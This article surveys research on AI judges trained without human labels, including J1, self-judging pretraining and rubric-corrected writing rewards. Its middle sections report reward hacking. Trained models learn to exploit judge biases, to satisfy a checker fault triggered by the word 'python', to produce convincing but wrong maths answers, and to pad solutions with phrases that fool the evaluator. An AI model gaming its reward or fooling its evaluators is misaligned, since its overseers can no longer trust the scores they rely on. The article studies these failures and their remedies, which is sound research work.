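Reasoning improved by only 2.5 points, even though Wang and colleagues had selected reasoning questions for training. That makes sense given how they built the pairs. Training on answers to the wrong question teaches a judge to check whether an answer fits the question, which the judge can do without following each step of an argument.

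The judge's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose only slightly, from 77.8% to 78.9%, while its agreement with HelpSteer2's human ratings rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Training on artificial pairs can therefore bring a judge closer to human preferences, but the gain depends heavily on the raters and the questions.

### Rewarding the correct verdict

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of pair for reinforcement learning. Its 22,000 pairs include 17,000 built from altered questions and 5,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems with known solutions. In the maths pairs, the rejected answer is a model's incorrect solution.

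For each pair, the judge writes a group of judgments. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and training makes judgments that score above the group's average more likely. *Self-Taught Evaluators* discarded failed judgments, but here they count toward the average and so affect what the model learns. Without being told how to reason, the model learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the answers it was given, which resembles the reference-guided grading that Zheng and colleagues set up by hand in 2023.

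To reduce position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues trained the main models on every pair in both orders. They also tried a stricter rule on the 8B model (8 billion parameters), which gave a reward only if the verdict was right in both orders. The share of checkable pairs that it judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. Even the 70B model, trained without the stricter rule, changed its verdict on 21.9% of these pairs when the answers were swapped. A version that scores each answer separately can't have position bias, though it sometimes gives both answers the same score.

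The main test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 12,700 pairs of answers in subjects such as maths, science and programming, where an independent check shows which answer is correct. The other contains 10,200 pairs that visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on.

| Judge | Checkable answers | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| J1, 8B | 59.2% | 60.3% |
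| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| J1, 70B | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5% | 68.0% |

The 70B judge gained 7.2 points on checkable answers and 0.4 on human preferences. Its largest gain on checkable answers was 12.9 points in mathematics, but it also gained about five to seven points in each of the other four areas, so it must have learned something more general than how to mark MATH problems.

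### Testing a judge that is meant to surpass people

The 0.4-point difference may mean that the training pairs taught the large model nothing about what people like, or the votes may not be able to measure the improvement. The table offers some support for the second explanation, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are 19 points apart on checkable answers but less than one point apart on human preferences. But people also vote for tone and layout, which have little to do with correctness, so a flat result doesn't prove that the votes are wrong.

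Measuring AI judges by their agreement with human labels is awkward for research that started from the limits of human judgment. If raters pick the worse answer in 20 of 100 pairs, a perfect judge agrees with them on 80. A judge that repeats half of their mistakes and makes none of its own agrees on 90, so it scores higher than the perfect judge. Silva and colleagues observe that researchers seldom examine AI judges beyond comparing them with human labels, and often ignore the biases in those labels.

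A judge can be trained without human labels on tasks whose answers software can check, but these cover only part of what people ask of a chatbot, and skill at judging them may not carry over to the rest. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, tested this with an 8B Llama model that solves a problem and then judges its own solution. In training, software checked the solutions to maths problems, and the model earned a reward when its verdict matched the check. On the MATH-500 test, the model's solutions were correct 52.3% of the time on average, and the one it rated highest out of eight was correct 60.9% of the time. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its verdicts were correct only 51.8% of the time, close to chance.

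Sample judgments suggest a reason. In mathematics, the model could check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. In science, it tended to guess the answer and mark the solution wrong if it differed from that guess. J1, which was larger and had also trained on chat questions, gained 4.7 points on science pairs, so some transfer is possible but can't be assumed.

Another Meta project, with the University of Washington, used no answer keys. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11B judge for models that handle both images and text. When a question had a short answer, the model answered it 16 times, and the most common answer was treated as the preferred one. For image descriptions, the model inserted errors, such as a wrong colour or number, into its own text. On one benchmark, accuracy at spotting invented details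 rose from 30.4% to 51.4%. On another, accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 32.9% on safety and from 59.0% to 59.1% on general quality.

Lin and colleagues attribute the safety result to their training pairs, which contained no deliberately harmful answers. A judge seems to learn best to detect the faults its makers know how to produce, though there are exceptions. The text judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* gained 22 points on safety from training on reasoning questions. Still, this limits the approach, because nobody knows how to produce the errors that matter most for superhuman judging.

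Surprisingly, majority votes worked better than the correct answers from the datasets, by about 9% on average on reasoning and visual questions, partly because they left the judge with more usable pairs. But a clear majority can still be wrong, as with the model that names Sydney as Australia's capital, so this finding probably holds only where the model is usually right.

### The human input that remains

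These methods don't need people to compare pairs of new answers, but they all still rely on people in other ways. The text questions in *Self-Taught Evaluators* and J1 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. J1 also needed the answer keys for its 5,000 maths problems. Meta-Rewarding used prompts written by a model, but it started with the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had made from human rankings. Whitehouse and colleagues selected the final version of J1 for its accuracy on RewardBench, so the benchmark's labels influenced the result even though the judge never trained on them.

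The largest human contribution is in the starting models. All three text projects began with "Instruct" versions of Llama, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their method needs a model that is already reasonably well aligned with those preferences. The projects therefore show that a judge can improve without new labels, which is enough to answer the complaints about cost and staleness, but not that a judge could have acquired its standards without people.

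### AI judges in pretraining

In 2026 the group began using AI judges much earlier, in pretraining, when a model normally learns to predict the next word of existing text, good or bad. Tan and colleagues, who include Weston, split documents into short passages and had a 1.4B Llama model write up to 16 continuations of each. A judge compared the continuations, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on the best and worst. In the main experiments they continued training an existing model, but they also trained some from scratch.

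When the goal was quality, the training judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-120B also compared the trained model's continuations with the original model's, and it preferred the trained model's in 86.3% of cases. That figure therefore partly measures how well the model had learned to produce text that this judge rates highly. In a variant with eight continuations, again evaluated by GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model's win rate was 84.3% when GPT-OSS-120B had also been the training judge and 72.1% when a smaller Llama model had been. Some of that 12-point difference may be due to the smaller judge providing worse training feedback, and 72.1% is still well above half. On standard tests with fixed answers, which involve no AI judge, the average score rose from 47.6 to 50.8.

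In a control experiment on safety, a model trained on its own continuations, with no judge to select them, collapsed into producing meaningless strings of words. GPT-OSS-120B still rated it 99.5% safe, which shows that a single score can be a poor measure of a model.

In *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), AI agents also write the questions, using sources such as research papers and court opinions, and an AI judge helps decide which questions are sound and difficult enough to train on.

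## What happens when the judge is wrong, and where people return

Every AI judge makes mistakes, but some mistakes harm training far more than others. If the judge errs at random, better answers still win more often than worse ones, and the model keeps improving, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

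Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse because the model can learn the pattern. Suppose a judge is too lenient with answers that end by claiming to have checked the result. When a model writes several wrong answers to a hard question, the one with that ending scores highest and becomes the preferred answer in a training pair. Training makes the ending more common, so the next round produces more pairs that reward it, and an error that affected a few answers soon affects most of them. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. The increasingly long answers of the first self-rewarding models and the meta-judge's drift towards high scores were probably mild cases.

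Egashira and colleagues planted a fault of this kind in a checker for simple arithmetic tasks, so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault. When a planted fault worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

### Errors that become more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts about mathematics. In each round, the small open model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems from GSM8K and judged every answer without seeing the solution. An accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem formed a preference pair for DPO. After two rounds, Zhou compared the model's verdicts on 1,319 test problems with the correct answers, which the model never saw when writing or judging.

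Zhou deliberately weakened the writer by making it answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, which held its accuracy to about 21%. Over the two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

The arithmetic behind these figures is simple:

pass rate = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

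Before training, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so the pass rate was 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65, or about 0.72. Accuracy barely changed during training, and the judge already accepted nearly every right answer, so almost all of the rise in the pass rate had to come from wrong answers. A judge overrates a model most when it accepts every answer, by 80 percentage points if the model is right 20% of the time and by 10 if it is right 90% of the time.

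As a control, Zhou ran the same training with the correct answers as the reward. The pass rate was not inflated and accuracy rose by about three points, which indicates that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO. After training on the judge's verdicts, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly laid out but contained bad arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so length did not cause the inflation either.

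Other judges fell for them too. The table shows the share of the model's wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel did hardly better than Llama alone. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. The run in the table had the lowest rate of three runs, which averaged 65%. Using the panel as the reward made things worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. A larger Qwen judge that played no part in the training accepted 85% of the model's wrong answers, up from 56%.

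Zhou's explanation is that a judge with no solution to compare against rates how plausible an answer looks, and that different models find similar answers plausible. If that is right, adding judges helps only when some of them check the answer in a different way.

### Making the judge answer first

The proposed fix is to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it is judging. A judge told only to solve the problem itself, and to reject the answer when unsure, still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write its own answer first and accept the other only if the two matched, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the other answer throughout. Hiding that answer altogether worked about as well. Zheng and colleagues had found something similar in 2023, when GPT-4 kept copying mistakes until it solved the problem in a separate call.

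The repair stopped the model from rewarding its own errors. The repaired judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs when it was used as a training reward. But the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

The headline numbers come from an artificial setting. When the models could reason normally, they were right 76% to 88% of the time before training, and the judge overrated them by only 9 to 13 points after training. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, it did not overrate them. A repeat with Gemma as both writer and judge showed the effect in three of five runs. The ordinary judge in that repeat was limited to 256 tokens (word fragments), while the repaired judge had 2,048 and could reason before judging, so the extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement.

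The effect can also occur without suppressed reasoning. Zhou had a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reason freely while writing 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then pick the one it judged best. Picking from 16 programs instead of taking a single one widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 percentage points to 59. The share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose from 27% to 29%.

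A more basic limit is that the repaired judge must be able to solve the problem. In the school maths experiment, it could do so about 93% of the time because only the writer had lost its ability to reason. On the coding problems, answering first reduced an 8B judge's overrating from 38 points to 23, but slightly increased it for the 1.7B model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, which rules out essays and most advice. It therefore helps least with the problems that motivated the search for superhuman feedback, where the judge struggles as much as the writer.

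### How much ground truth is enough

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used the same school maths problems but let the model write out its reasoning. After each solution, they asked it "Is the answer correct?" and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the correct answers, so a model can evidently improve a great deal by training on its own judgments before anything goes wrong.

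With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Giving the evaluator the true answers to some of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable with true answers for 10% of them and slipped only slightly with 1%.

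Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern more widely: self-generated rewards collapse in long training runs, and a little outside checking recovers most of the loss. But most of their evidence for collapse concerns rewards that involve no written judgment:

- **Majority votes.** The model's most common answer counts as correct, as it did for Lin and colleagues. On small sets of problems this can work very well. It raised one model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. In a longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps, while the reward itself kept rising.
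- **Model confidence.** An answer earns more if the model is surer of it, much as in the theorem by Fu and colleagues. These rewards look stable in short runs and collapse in longer ones.
- **Written judgments.** This is the kind of reward that Yuan and colleagues used, and the evidence on it is more mixed.

When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited rubric points that were undeserved grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. In another experiment, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, and the models being trained learned to exploit six. Judges that reason at length are harder to fool, but Liu and colleagues found that models trained against them learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to check the results.

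Given these findings, AI judges could perhaps do nearly all of the judging if a small amount of ground truth corrects them. In one study, the majority answer earned a reward only if the proof checker Lean could confirm it, and one model then averaged 35.4 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6 for training on true answers. Other results suggest that a small amount may not be enough. Labels for 20% of problems prevented the collapse of majority voting when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random. Egashira and colleagues had to use a correct checker at every second training step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the faulty pattern. The 1% figure comes from one small model on one set of school problems, so it is poor evidence for a general rule.

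Weston's group has its own evidence that AI judges cannot easily replace real checks. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, trained a 4B model to write programs in conversation with a simulated user. When they selected the training tasks by running candidate solutions against tests, the model's average benchmark score rose from 21.0 to 34.0. When an AI judge selected the tasks by comparing candidate solutions with a correct one, the score reached only 25.0.

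### AI judges and expert writing

The group found a larger fault when AI judges evaluated prose, which has no answer key. Li and colleagues removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges compared each replacement with the original, in both orders, and preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 supplied a rubric for each paper, the AI-written section won every time.

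The rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should mention, so they rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised authors who left things out on purpose.

The preference is a mistake only if the experts' sections are better. Li and colleagues assume they are, but report no test in which people compared the two. *LitReview Arena* (2026) supports the assumption, at least for literature reviews. Experts in that study ranked reviews written by people first, while an AI judge gave those reviews an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490.

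The group's remedy uses existing expert writing to correct the judge, in a cycle that runs as follows:

1. A model writes its own continuation of a text whose real continuation came from an expert.
2. A language model writes a rubric from a general instruction, and an AI judge uses it to score both versions.
3. Another model looks at the cases where the expert lost and revises the instruction, so that later rubrics favour the expert.
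4. Reinforcement learning trains the writer against the new rubrics. The cycle then starts again with the improved writer, until no rubric can find a difference.

In a pilot with 13 papers, revising the rubrics raised the average score of the experts' sections from 3.4 to 5.0 and lowered the model's from 7.6 to 2.7, on papers not used for the revisions. The revised rubrics rewarded concision and attention to each section's purpose. They also put high-quality papers further ahead of GPT-5.6's writing than they put low-quality papers, which suggests that they measure more than whether a person wrote the text.

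Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on three kinds of writing. GPT-5.6 scored the results against the learned rubrics, on a scale on which the human originals score 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

Training on a corrected judge can still lead to reward hacking. After one round of training on papers, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human authors. On the next set of rubrics, written to expose its remaining faults, it scored 7.0, while the untrained model scored 10.4. A second round fixed this. In the story task, the rubric score rose even as the model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. Adding a short program that measured features like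 sentence length brought the average back to about 20 without lowering the score.

Meta described the method in September 2026 in a blog post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI*. "Slop" is a common name for poor machine-written text. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) quotes Weston's announcement on X: "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". The human evidence for this claim is 38 comparisons of the trained and untrained models, all judged by the researchers themselves. They preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 comparisons of sections for their own papers and in 19 of 20 comparisons of stories.

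They didn't know which model had written which text, and results this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance. But the results show only that the model improved on its starting point, since nobody compared its writing with that of human experts or stronger models. Li and colleagues call both checks small and preliminary, and the Wikipedia result alone makes "solved" hard to defend.

The method needs no new human labels, but it still relies on human judgment, because the researchers chose stories by winners of prizes such as the Pulitzer and Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as good. The reward then favours whatever distinguishes this writing from the model's. This can raise the standard above that of ordinary raters, but the cycle stops once the rubrics can no longer be used to distinguish the model's writing from the experts'. Yuan and colleagues had wanted feedback that goes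 beyond human ability, and this procedure has no way to identify writing that is better than the best human examples.

### Keeping people in the research

Weston had already argued for a larger human role in a December 2025 paper with Foerster, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They called the goal of AI that improves itself without people misguided, arguing that it is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. They want AI systems built to do research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the results. They expect this to be faster because people and AI systems are currently good at different things. They also expect it to be safer because people can steer each step, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal with nobody to correct it.

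Weston and Foerster's proposal concerns who directs AI research. They are not retracting the work on self-rewarding or asking human raters to go back to labelling answers. They still describe AI judges as a standard building block of the most advanced models, and they expect successful collaboration to end in a system that can improve itself. But they list the reliability of self-generated judgments as an open issue, along with making sure that such judgments reflect human values.

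In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 437*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He thinks automated AI research is probably close, and wonders whether the proposal expresses the anxiety of researchers "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". Weston and Foerster offered no experiment that addresses this doubt.

Li and colleagues later had an AI agent design tests that would be difficult for AI systems, with varying amounts of human direction. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the test that the agent designed alone. When a person gave the agent one sentence of direction, Claude scored 83.1 on one test and 90.7 on another. With detailed instructions and hand-picked sources, those scores fell to 65.9 and 84.4. The comparison is rough because the agent worked alone only once and chose a different subject for that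 test. AI judges also graded the answers and decided which tests were valid. Li and colleagues expect the benefit of human direction to change as models become more capable. If it shrinks, the claim that collaboration is faster will weaken, but people could still have safety reasons to stay involved.
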